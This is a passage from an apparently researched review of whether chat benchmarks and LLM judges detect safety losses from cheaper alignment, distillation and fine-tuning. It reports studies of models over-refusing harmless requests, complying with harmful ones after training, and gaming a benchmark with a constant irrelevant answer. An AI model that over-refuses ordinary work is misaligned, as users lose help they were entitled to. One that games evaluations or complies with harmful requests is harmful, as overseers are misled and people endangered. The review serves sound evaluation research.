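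Omissions were harder to catch. On the same hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 90%, but it caught only 59% of omissions, fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was similar on a second hard set, built without reference to the judges' mistakes, where the two judges best at noticing omitted qualifications were among the three worst overall. This is worrying for anyone checking a cheaper recipe, because a model that has lost some of its safety training may leave out a warning without stating anything false.

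Recent results on LLM judges are mixed. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of error to answers to questions from Google searches and checked whether factuality scores fell accordingly. LLM judges tracked the errors less reliably than methods that check claims more explicitly.

Judges can also detect unnecessary refusals. *RankJudge* (2026) plants flaws in multi-turn conversations, and in one case all five frontier judges found the flawed turn and labelled it an unnecessary refusal. This is a single example, but it fits the earlier estimate that over-refusal of ordinary prompts is the easiest change to detect with a win rate.

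### Telling the judge what to care about

The obvious fix for a judge that puts too much weight on style is to tell it not to. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested a version of this on Arena-Hard v2.0 by having GPT-4.1 judge the same two models' answers to the same 500 prompts under different instructions. The standard instructions ask about helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and errors. The alternative made accuracy the main criterion, even when the less accurate answer was more helpful, and kept helpfulness and safety as constraints.

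The total score moved by only 0.49 points, well within the margin of error, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 26.9% of prompts. When Yorke reran the same standard instructions, 21.2% of outcomes also changed. After allowing for how often each set of instructions gave a different outcome when rerun, the new criteria accounted for about 6.7 percentage points. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

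The total may have stayed stable because the judge largely ignored the new priorities, or because the two models were about equally accurate, so stricter judging would favour neither. Yorke's data can't distinguish between these explanations because she had no correct answers to check the verdicts against. She also chose two models that scored close to 50% against each other, which makes changes in individual verdicts more common. The prompts were all coding and maths questions, so the safety constraint hardly applied.

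Instructions can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether 600 answers were correct. Prompt design rarely affected accuracy, but a detailed prompt lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Two teams with different judges could therefore report very different error rates for the same answers. A team comparing an old model with a new one should at least use the same judge and prompt for both.

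### What the repairs can fix

The main argument for LLM judges is that they predict people's preferences at a small fraction of the cost of asking them. There is good evidence that they do predict them. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which people had a preference. Rankings agree even better than single verdicts. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

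Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, because two raters who guessed would sometimes agree too. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between kappa and raw agreement, since two raters who agree 85% of the time, and would agree 50% of the time by guessing, have a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa presumably includes them. Much of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie, which is a fairly mild fault.

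Pasch found that voters on Chatbot Arena chose ethical refusals far less often than normal answers. Kireyev points out that this comparison is not causally adjusted, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of prompts that models refuse. But if people do tend to vote against refusals, including correct ones, a judge that matches their votes perfectly will do the same. High agreement with human votes is therefore not evidence that a judge rewards correct refusals.

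AlpacaEval's length correction and Chatbot Arena's style control make judges fairer in other ways, by making it harder for a change in style to hide a change in substance. Newer judges may need the length correction less. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between the answers, though they used only one judging prompt. These corrections alone don't make a score trustworthy. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

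Length correction might hide some over-refusal. Refusals are usually short, so if a model loses mainly when it refuses, the regression could attribute part of those losses to length and remove them from the score.

Automated judges can strongly prefer an answer because it appears first or second. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found that GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts on 58% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51% of the Arena-Hard ones when the order of the answers was swapped. Many of these comparisons were probably between answers of similar quality. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels the bias, but leaves fewer comparisons that clearly favor one model.

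Judges make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy on a general set of answer pairs, but 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the correlation between their errors was 0.60, which made the panel equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge alone. A wrong verdict does not necessarily mean that a judge preferred the more harmful answer, because the dataset also has labels for helpfulness. Still, the lower accuracy suggests that strong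 results on general comparisons may not carry over to safety.

A team can also tell the judge to score safety, as *When Judgment Becomes Noise* already did. Under its instructions, the assistant should respond only to the safe parts of a prompt if a complete answer would break a law or might hurt someone. With suitable prompts, such an instruction might lead a judge that had rewarded compliance to start rewarding refusal.

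But these repairs all change the judge, which evaluates only answers to the benchmark's prompts. If no prompt calls for a refusal, even an unbiased judge that gives safety heavy weight would correctly rate a model that has lost the ability to refuse equal to one that has kept it. If a few prompts do, repairing the judge still helps little, because the earlier estimate of a 0.2-point fall already assumed a judge that always prefers the correct refusal.

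Better judges help more with measuring honesty, because ordinary prompts give a model many chances to make things up. A judge that recognises 96% of wrong answers will penalise inventions that an older one missed. But it still measures accuracy rather than honesty, because it can't detect whether the model believed a false statement.

### Programs that check instructions

IFEval avoids the problems of using a judge because it checks answers with a program. The program gives the same result every time it checks the same answer, whereas Yorke's judge changed its verdict on a fifth of the prompts. The program also isn't biased toward long answers, bold type or a friendly tone, and anyone can read the code to see exactly what it rewards.

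One drawback of IFEval is that it gives honesty no weight. Suppose someone added Feuer and colleagues' four faults to IFEval answers. Answers with a wrong fact would still pass if they kept the required words and format. Sarcastic answers would too, although they lost nearly all their score with an LLM judge. Concise answers might fail, but only where the prompt set a minimum length.

Using the two kinds of test together covers more of what users want. Liu and colleagues combined IFEval with AlignEval, their benchmark of how well a model judges other models' answers. The combined ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. This is an impressive result for a team that wants to know which model people will prefer. However, the ranking also reflects how Chatbot Arena's voters view refusals, and AlignEval doesn't evaluate the tested model's own answers.

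## Cheaper ways to align a base model, tested on chat quality and safety

The experiments on judges kept the tested model fixed and altered its answers. Researchers can also train copies of one unaligned base model with recipes of different cost, then give each copy a general benchmark and a safety test. If the general benchmark could replace the safety test, models with similar general scores would also have similar safety scores.

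Instruction-following benchmarks sometimes miss large differences in safety. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared several models built on the base model Llama 3.1 405B. After SFT alone, the Tülu model scored 30.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 82.4% on IFEval. Nous Hermes 3, which another developer trained from the same base, scored almost the same, with 30.2% and 81.9%. But on an average of six safety tests, the Tülu model scored 87.7 and Nous Hermes 3 scored 65.8.

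The two developers used different data and probably had different aims, so the 22-point gap may have had nothing to do with cost. To find out what a cheaper recipe drops, we need comparisons that mainly vary the recipe.

### Small datasets

LIMA, from 2023, is the best-known evidence that a small dataset can be enough to align a base model. The model's answers matched or beat GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. The paper describes 30 of those prompts as potentially sensitive, and the model responded safely to 24 of them, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

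With so few prompts, these results are very imprecise. The 95% interval for LIMA's rate of safe responses runs from about 63% to 91% on the sensitive prompts and from about 31% to 83% on the malicious ones. Zhou and colleagues also give no results on the 30 prompts for the models they compared LIMA with, so we can't tell how much safety a fuller procedure would have added.

The six unsafe answers had little effect on the headline result. Even if raters marked all six as worse than GPT-4's and would have marked safe answers as equal or better, a perfectly safe LIMA would have scored 45% instead of 43%. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the 43%, which is about 2.9 points.

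Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. They trained smaller 7B models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6. Training on better answers and more varied prompts raised the grade, but adding more examples alone did little. This supports the claim that less is more, at least for helpfulness. They didn't grade safety, so the experiment couldn't show whether larger datasets would have improved it.

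Feuer and colleagues later measured both. They compared versions of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT on datasets of very different sizes, and fitted a line through each set of scores against the logarithm of dataset size. Size explained 76% of the variation in safety scores but only 28% of the variation in Arena-Hard scores. Models trained on larger datasets still tended to do better on Arena-Hard, as 28% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. When the comparison also included models based on Mistral 7B, the figures fell to 57% for safety and 26% for Arena-Hard. A team that cut its dataset would therefore have been much more likely to see the damage on a safety test than on Arena-Hard.

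Instruction-following tests did much better than Arena-Hard here. Dataset size explained 85% of the variation in a combined score from IFEval and a similar test, so models with low instruction-following scores would often have had low safety scores too. This is the best evidence for using such tests as a proxy for safety. But the two scores probably moved together because large datasets tend to contain more of everything, including refusals. They would no longer do so if a recipe kept the instruction-following data and dropped the refusals.

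*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data list for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples, compared with 13 safety examples in LIMA. But CoCoNot makes up only 0.5% of Olmo 3's SFT data, while safety examples made up 1.3% of LIMA. A team that picked 1,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples at random would get about five from CoCoNot.

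Feuer and colleagues' result is also a correlation between datasets that differ in much more than size. The larger ones may have more varied prompts, which the researchers consider important, or may come from teams that cared more about safety. Training on random subsets of a single dataset would better isolate the effect of size.

Their safety score covers much more than refusals, combining 12 public tests with about 129,000 questions in total. About 58,500 of the questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias, and only 550 come from XSTest and a similar test, which include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The published margins of error are consistent with a score that counts every question equally, in which case BBQ accounts for 45% of the score, and a model could start refusing many harmless requests with almost no effect on it. On WMDP, another of the tests, wrong answers about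 hazardous subjects count as safe, so a model can look safer because it knows less.

### Adding preference optimisation

A team can save money by stopping after SFT or by using DPO instead of RLHF. Feuer and colleagues tested the first option by comparing three models before and after DPO training on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The arrows in this table show the change from SFT alone to SFT plus DPO.

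| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard | Safety | Instruction following | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix, 330,000 examples | 4.3 → 12.4 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| UltraChat, 200,000 examples | 9.2 → 13.8 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 18.0 → 40.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 |

After SFT alone, Arena-Hard ranks the three models in the opposite order to the safety score. Training on Magpie, a synthetic dataset written entirely by an aligned model, gives the best chat score and the worst safety score, so a team that chose its training data by Arena-Hard would have picked the least safe model. Instruction-following scores rank the models in the same order as safety. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a higher Arena-Hard win rate can go with lower safety when all the models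 share a base.

DPO then raised both scores for all three models. For Magpie the gains were large, at 22.8 points on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on safety, so a team that skipped DPO would have had some warning from the win rate. For the Tulu mix, the Arena-Hard score nearly tripled while safety rose by only 0.4 points, so the size of a gain in win rate is a poor guide to the gain in safety. Even after DPO, the Magpie model was less safe than the Tulu model without it, despite scoring more than nine times as high on Arena-Hard.

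World knowledge, which Feuer and colleagues use to measure honesty, fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three cases. This is better read as a loss of accuracy than of honesty.

They also compared five preference methods with the same UltraChat model. One of them, ORPO, saves memory because it doesn't need DPO's frozen copy of the model. It raised every general score (Arena-Hard from 4.4 to 11.5, instruction following from 41.4 to 42.9 and world knowledge from 23.2 to 23.6) but lowered safety from 47.9 to 43.1. The other four methods changed safety by about a point or less.

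Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The paper gives two Arena-Hard scores for the UltraChat model before preference training, 9.2 and 4.4, and two safety scores after DPO, 48.5 and 46.8. The ±0.3 margins on the safety scores account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The drop of almost five points with ORPO is harder to attribute to such variation.

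For the largest Tülu 3 model, preference optimisation mostly improved chat. DPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its safety average fell from 87.7 to 85.5. A final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers brought the two scores to 51.4% and 86.7. If Lambert and colleagues had stopped after SFT to save money, the win rate would have indicated a large loss of quality, but the model would have been slightly safer.

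The pattern is similar in a newer family of models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints that its developers released after each stage of training. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged to give real help with a harmful request.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate on AILuminate |
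|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced most of the safety improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both the Instruct branch and the Think branch, which trains the model to reason before answering. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model after SFT. That model was the safest of the aligned Instruct checkpoints, although it had the least training.

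This measure counts only unsafe answers, so a model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero. The SFT model may have refused more harmless requests, and DPO may have corrected that while adding a few more unsafe answers. Without also testing how often each model refuses harmless requests, we can't tell whether DPO made the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to answer.

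Latif and colleagues also tested models that Olmo's developers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning and no SFT. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench depended heavily on the training tasks. The rate was 10.3% for a model trained on instruction following, 35.1% for maths, and 55.7% for general tasks, which was worse than the base model's rate. A low rate in this group may not mean that the model learned to refuse, because a useless answer to a harmful request also counts as safe.

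The second way to make alignment cheaper is to keep preference optimisation but replace RLHF with DPO. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) compared the two on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B. They first trained each model with SFT on about 100,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then trained one copy with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and another with DPO.

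Neither PPO nor DPO reliably improved the five properties measured. Toxicity hardly changed. Averaged over the models and both methods, stereotypical bias rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Only ethics scores improved. The models originally failed to recognise 56.8% of morally wrong actions, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, so the cheaper method, DPO, did only two percentage points worse than PPO on this test.

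Some of these changes may have a common cause. The bias test counts how often a model says yes when asked whether it agrees with a biased statement. The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and since every action in it is wrong, yes is always the right answer. A model that became more likely to say yes would look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more agreeable, but they use this to explain only the bias result.

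Most of the harm to truthfulness and bias came from SFT, so a team could not have avoided it by skipping the preference stage. The models were small, and the preference data was not written with most of the five properties in mind. The experiment did not measure chat win rate, so we can't tell whether a general benchmark would have detected the changes. The results still weaken the assumption that the more expensive procedure is always safer.

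### Copying a stronger model's answers

In 2023 many developers hoped to avoid most of the cost of alignment by training on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Most of their training data was ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They then paid about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts.

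The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, fell after imitation, from 20% to 15% for the 13B model and from 17% to 10% for the 7B model. ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on tests of coding and general knowledge didn't improve either.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, and a second ChatGPT answer 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two machine learning algorithms with a neat overview, list and summary, but nearly everything it said was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise would easily miss these errors. GPT-4's judgments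 showed the same trends as the workers'.

The format may explain part of the drop on Natural Questions. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chatty answer containing the right name could count as wrong. When the researchers instead trained the 13B model on 6,000 short questions and answers in the benchmark's style, it scored 27%, well above the base model. But the format can't explain the mistakes about algorithms.

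Imitation did better on toxicity. Gudibande and colleagues tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that may lead a model to write something offensive. As they added imitation data, the continuations became less toxic, because the models learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The models learned this without a purpose-written safety dataset, presumably because some of the conversations people shared included ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers conclude that imitation is a good way to avoid paying for safety training data.

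This result favours the cheaper recipe, but it covers only part of safety. An automated classifier scored the text for offensive language, so polite instructions for making a weapon would pass. The comparison was also with the base models before imitation training, so it shows that imitation added some safety, but not how much of ChatGPT's safety training it failed to reproduce.

Gudibande and colleagues suggest that imitation can harm accuracy because a student model learns to guess when it trains on answers containing facts it doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tried to avoid this by fitting the training answers to what the model already knows. The researchers trained the Olmo 3 7B base with SFT alone, using rewritten answers from a public set of conversations, and then checked how many of the model's factual claims a source supported.

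Their model had a higher share of supported claims than any of Olmo's checkpoints, including those trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. It made about as many supported claims in total, so the higher share didn't come just from saying less. Better data had improved factual accuracy as much as two further stages of training. Olmo's later stages also improved factual accuracy, but Latif and colleagues found that the Instruct model was safest before them, so a test of one property would have been a poor guide to the other, even within a single training run.

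### Replacing training with a prompt

The alignment methods that need the least training compute leave the model's weights unchanged. In the original study of URIAL, one such method, Lin and colleagues used 800 ordinary prompts to score helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and 200 red-team or malicious prompts to score safety. GPT-4 graded the first five and ChatGPT graded safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The safety prompts were meant to test harmlessness, so over-refusal appears only in a few case studies.

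One method searched 800,000 instructions and answers for those most similar to the user's request and put them in the prompt as examples. With this method, a Llama 2 7B base model scored 3.98 for helpfulness and 2.17 for safety. Meta's RLHF-trained version of the same model scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 4.10, but much higher for safety, at 5.00.

URIAL's fixed prompt closed most of that gap, scoring 4.22 for helpfulness and 4.29 for safety. On Mistral 7B, it beat the official fine-tuned model by 4.57 to 4.36 for helpfulness and 4.92 to 4.75 for safety. A cheaper method can therefore match or beat ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of test. However, URIAL's prompt does address safety, through the example about torture and a system prompt, adapted from Llama-2-chat, with an instruction to give harmless answers.

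Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took this prompt apart. They removed its formatting markers, its system prompt and its worked examples in every combination, and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 100 ordinary and 100 safety prompts. The clearest case is the 7B model without formatting markers:

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety |
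|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and examples | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.03 | 3.78 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Examples only | 4.36 | 4.69 | 4.12 | 3.78 | 4.53 | 4.17 |

Dropping the system prompt shortened the input from 889 to 790 tokens. Four of the five general scores rose and depth stayed the same, but safety fell by 0.83 points. A team that checked only general quality would have concluded that the system prompt wasn't worth including.

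The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but we can put a limit on the error in the safety result. Scores between 1 and 5 with an average of 4.17 have a variance of at most (5 − 4.17) × (4.17 − 1), or about 2.6. With 100 prompts, the standard error is then at most √(2.6/100), or about 0.16. The scores with the system prompt averaged 5.00, the maximum, so they add almost no error. The fall in safety is therefore at least five standard errors. The rise of 0.11 in helpfulness could easily be chance, but the loss in safety would have been just as hard to detect from an unchanged helpfulness score.

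The effect was smaller in larger models. Without formatting markers, dropping the system prompt lowered the safety score from 4.92 to 4.70 for the 13B model and from 5.00 to 4.99 for the 70B model. In a similar result from Lin and colleagues, a 70B model given the system prompt and a single worked example, about renewable energy, scored 4.88 for safety. A strong base model may need only a hint that it should behave like a careful assistant. All of these models are from the 2023 Llama 2 family. Newer base models were trained on far more text written by AI assistants and may need even less.

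Huang and colleagues also found that helpfulness and safety can move in opposite directions. With no prompt, the 7B base model scored 1.61 for helpfulness and 2.12 for safety. Adding only the formatting markers, which let it recognise a question and answer it, raised helpfulness to 2.68 and lowered safety to 1.47. The 13B and 70B models changed in the same way. Safety fell because a model that produces repetitive nonsense gives a malicious user little help, while one that can follow instructions also follows harmful ones until it is taught to refuse.

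### Which tests the papers report

Feuer and colleagues also counted how many papers rely on chat benchmarks. They checked the main text of 19 papers on alignment methods and datasets from 2022 to 2024. Eight used only LLM judges, and 11 used only preference comparisons of some kind. LIMA is one of the 11, although it also checked 30 sensitive prompts, so the tally may slightly overstate this reliance.

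Papers from 2025 and 2026 make similar choices. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains on a selected 33% of a preference dataset. Its abstract reports "comparable or superior alignment performance" to the full dataset, based on MT-Bench, Evol-Instruct and AlpacaEval. All three test general quality, so "alignment" here means roughly what a win rate measures. The omitted two-thirds of the data could have included most of the safety comparisons without much effect on that result.

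*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which distils a larger model's preferences into small models, uses AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, plus a maths test because the training data includes maths problems. By the same reasoning, a study should include a safety test whenever its training data includes harmful requests. The researchers chose their judge carefully, picking a Llama model that agreed with people 69.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the judge rewards correct refusals.

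*Less is More* (2025) comes closer to testing safety. It trains small Llama models with DPO on 2,000 selected preference pairs, and GPT-4 judges their responses on three datasets. One is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, so some of the prompts probably call for a refusal. But a single win rate over the whole dataset mixes those prompts with ordinary ones. Reporting a separate win rate for each group would take almost no extra work.

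In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small aligned model writes the beginning of each answer and a large, unaligned base model writes the rest. This could preserve a good deal of safety, because Lin and colleagues found that alignment changes the first tokens of an answer most, and a refusal usually starts there. The paper reports that the method does not harm the base model's performance on downstream tasks, but this doesn't show whether the base model would continue a refusal that the small model had started. Testing that requires harmful prompts.

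A weak opponent can also make a win rate less sensitive, because an answer can get much worse and still win. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses LoRA to train already instruction-tuned models, and compares their answers on 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. A model labelled "Base", presumably the one before the new training, already won 773 of the comparisons, tied 2 and lost 30.

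Developers know about some of these problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) discusses whether AlpacaEval is useful and says, "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it." A paper proposing a cheaper method has to compare its results with those of earlier papers, which used the same benchmarks. Adding a safety test means rerunning the earlier methods too, which reduces the saving.

Teams that publish a complete recipe for a model tend to test more broadly. Lambert and colleagues included safety in the tests that guided Tülu 3's training. For the other skills, they also set aside tests that they didn't look at during development, to check whether they had tuned the recipe too closely to the tests they were using, but they set aside none for safety.

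## Distilling and fine-tuning models that were already aligned

Many teams download a model that a large developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, then adapt it to their own work with harmless examples. This saves them nearly all the cost of aligning a base model themselves. It also makes any loss of alignment easier to measure, because they can test the same model before and after the change.

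Researchers usually measure the loss with a harmful compliance rate, equivalent to the unsafe rate in the Olmo 3 results. Studies use different requests and judges, so these rates are comparable only within a study.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

When base models imitated ChatGPT in 2023, they picked up some of its refusals. A student model that already refuses harmful requests can instead lose some of its own. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The students learned partly from Dolly's answers and partly from the probability that the teacher gave each possible next token.

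The researchers trained the students in two formats. In the chat format, special markers separated the user's turn from the assistant's, as they do in normal use. The plain format had the same text without the markers. All the main tests used the chat format. The general score was the average ROUGE-L over four instruction-following test sets. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

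| Student model | Training | General score | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 19.8 | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| | Plain format | 24.8 | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| | Chat format | 29.0 | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 22.4 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| | Plain format | 23.6 | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| | Chat format | 30.2 | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 22.5 | 36.3% | 17.7% |
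| | Plain format | 24.0 | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| | Chat format | 29.0 | 41.0% | 30.8% |

In all three families, the chat format gave the best general score and the worst safety scores, so a team that chose the format by general score would have picked the least safe version. The size of the general gain also didn't predict the size of the safety loss. All three students ended up with general scores of about 29 or 30, but harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points for Gemma and by less than 5 for the other two.

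Budathoki and colleagues also mixed the formats. When they raised the share of chat-format examples from half to all, Gemma's general score had nearly levelled off, rising from 29.6 to 30.2, but its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 38.9% to 51.4%.

These gains are in ROUGE-L, not win rate, so an LLM judge might still have preferred the original models' answers. Part of the gain probably comes from the students learning to write like Dolly, since one of the four test sets is from Dolly. Distillation also may not be the main cause of the loss, because ordinary SFT on the same data in the chat format raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did.

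### Distilled reasoning models

Developers also use distillation to turn ordinary chat models into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to instruction-tuned models of similar size from the same families. The study used maths as its general measure and ran no chat benchmark. The reasoning models did much better at maths. For example, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.8% to 70.8%.

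When asked whether an everyday action was wrong, the distilled models refused to answer 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, and their accuracy fell from 59.1% to 52.5%. Yet the share of harmful requests they handled safely also fell, from 80% to 20%. Greater caution would explain the extra refusals but not the drop in safe responses. The distilled models seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

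The distilled models were better at protecting private data. Each prompt in this test listed several people's email addresses or similar details, followed by a request for one of them. When the prompt also included three examples of declining such requests, the leak rate was 5.1% for the distilled models and 22.4% for the others. With no examples, the rates were 81.5% and 86.3%. The distilled models refused more often in these tests too, so their better privacy protection and their needless refusals of ethics questions may have the same cause.

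The 32% refusal rate for the distilled models may be too high, because some responses counted as refusals may still have given a verdict. Another group of models in the study, trained with SFT on written-out reasoning, refused 82.7% of the ethics questions and got 25.7% right. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either some "refusals" contained a correct verdict or the accuracy figure leaves refusals out.

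The comparison is also an imperfect before-and-after test. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, point out that DeepSeek built some of its distilled models from base models with no instruction tuning. One of these base models, Qwen2.5 14B, was the starting point for a distilled model in Kini and colleagues' comparison, so that distilled model may never have had the safety training it appears to have lost.

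Llama 3.1 70B Instruct gives a cleaner baseline, since it was already aligned before distillation. Li and colleagues found that its harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. Because the prompts were adversarially worded, these figures measure robustness more than ordinary refusal. On the same kind of prompt, a distilled Qwen3 8B was safer than the original. The study tested only safety, so it can't show whether a general benchmark would have distinguished these two cases.

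### Distilling safety itself

Training the student on the teacher's answers to harmful requests as well might prevent the loss. In deliberative alignment, the teacher is a reasoning model that receives a written safety policy along with each prompt. The student then trains on the teacher's reasoning and answers, without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students, on a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts.

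Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. The students' general ability depended more clearly on the teacher. When Qwen2.5 14B learned from a 1.5B teacher, it lost 48% to 57% of its general score, which was measured with maths problems and knowledge questions. Some weaker teachers produced safer students but damaged their general ability more, so the general score would have been a poor way to choose the teacher that produces the safest student.

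The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and for many of the requests that a student had failed on the first try, more than half of the answers were safe. A test that samples one answer per request will therefore give somewhat different results from run to run, even if the model hasn't changed.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three aligned student models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. After training, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3 8B's increase, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant.

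Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell for all three, so a general test would have given some warning. But the drops were similar for Gemma (7.6 points) and Llama (7.8 points), although Gemma's safety declined far more. The researchers suspect that o1-mini's more nuanced responses, which partly engage with a sensitive topic, taught the students to do the same. When they removed such responses from the training data, two of the students became safer than before distillation.

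### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model can become less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data.

A follow-up, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the result depends on the model. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks. They measured each model's score on the task and its compliance with the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. They did not compare general chat quality before and after fine-tuning.

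| Training task | Llama 2 7B: task score | Llama 2 7B: harmful compliance | Gemma 1.1 7B: task score | Gemma 1.1 7B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 25.5 → 51.7 | 1.5% → 23.4% | 36.0 → 51.5 | 1.8% → 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 14.9 → 99.1 | 1.5% → 15.4% | 88.0 → 99.2 | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| School maths | 25.5 → 41.7 | 1.5% → 3.3% | 28.5 → 63.3 | 1.8% → 2.9% |

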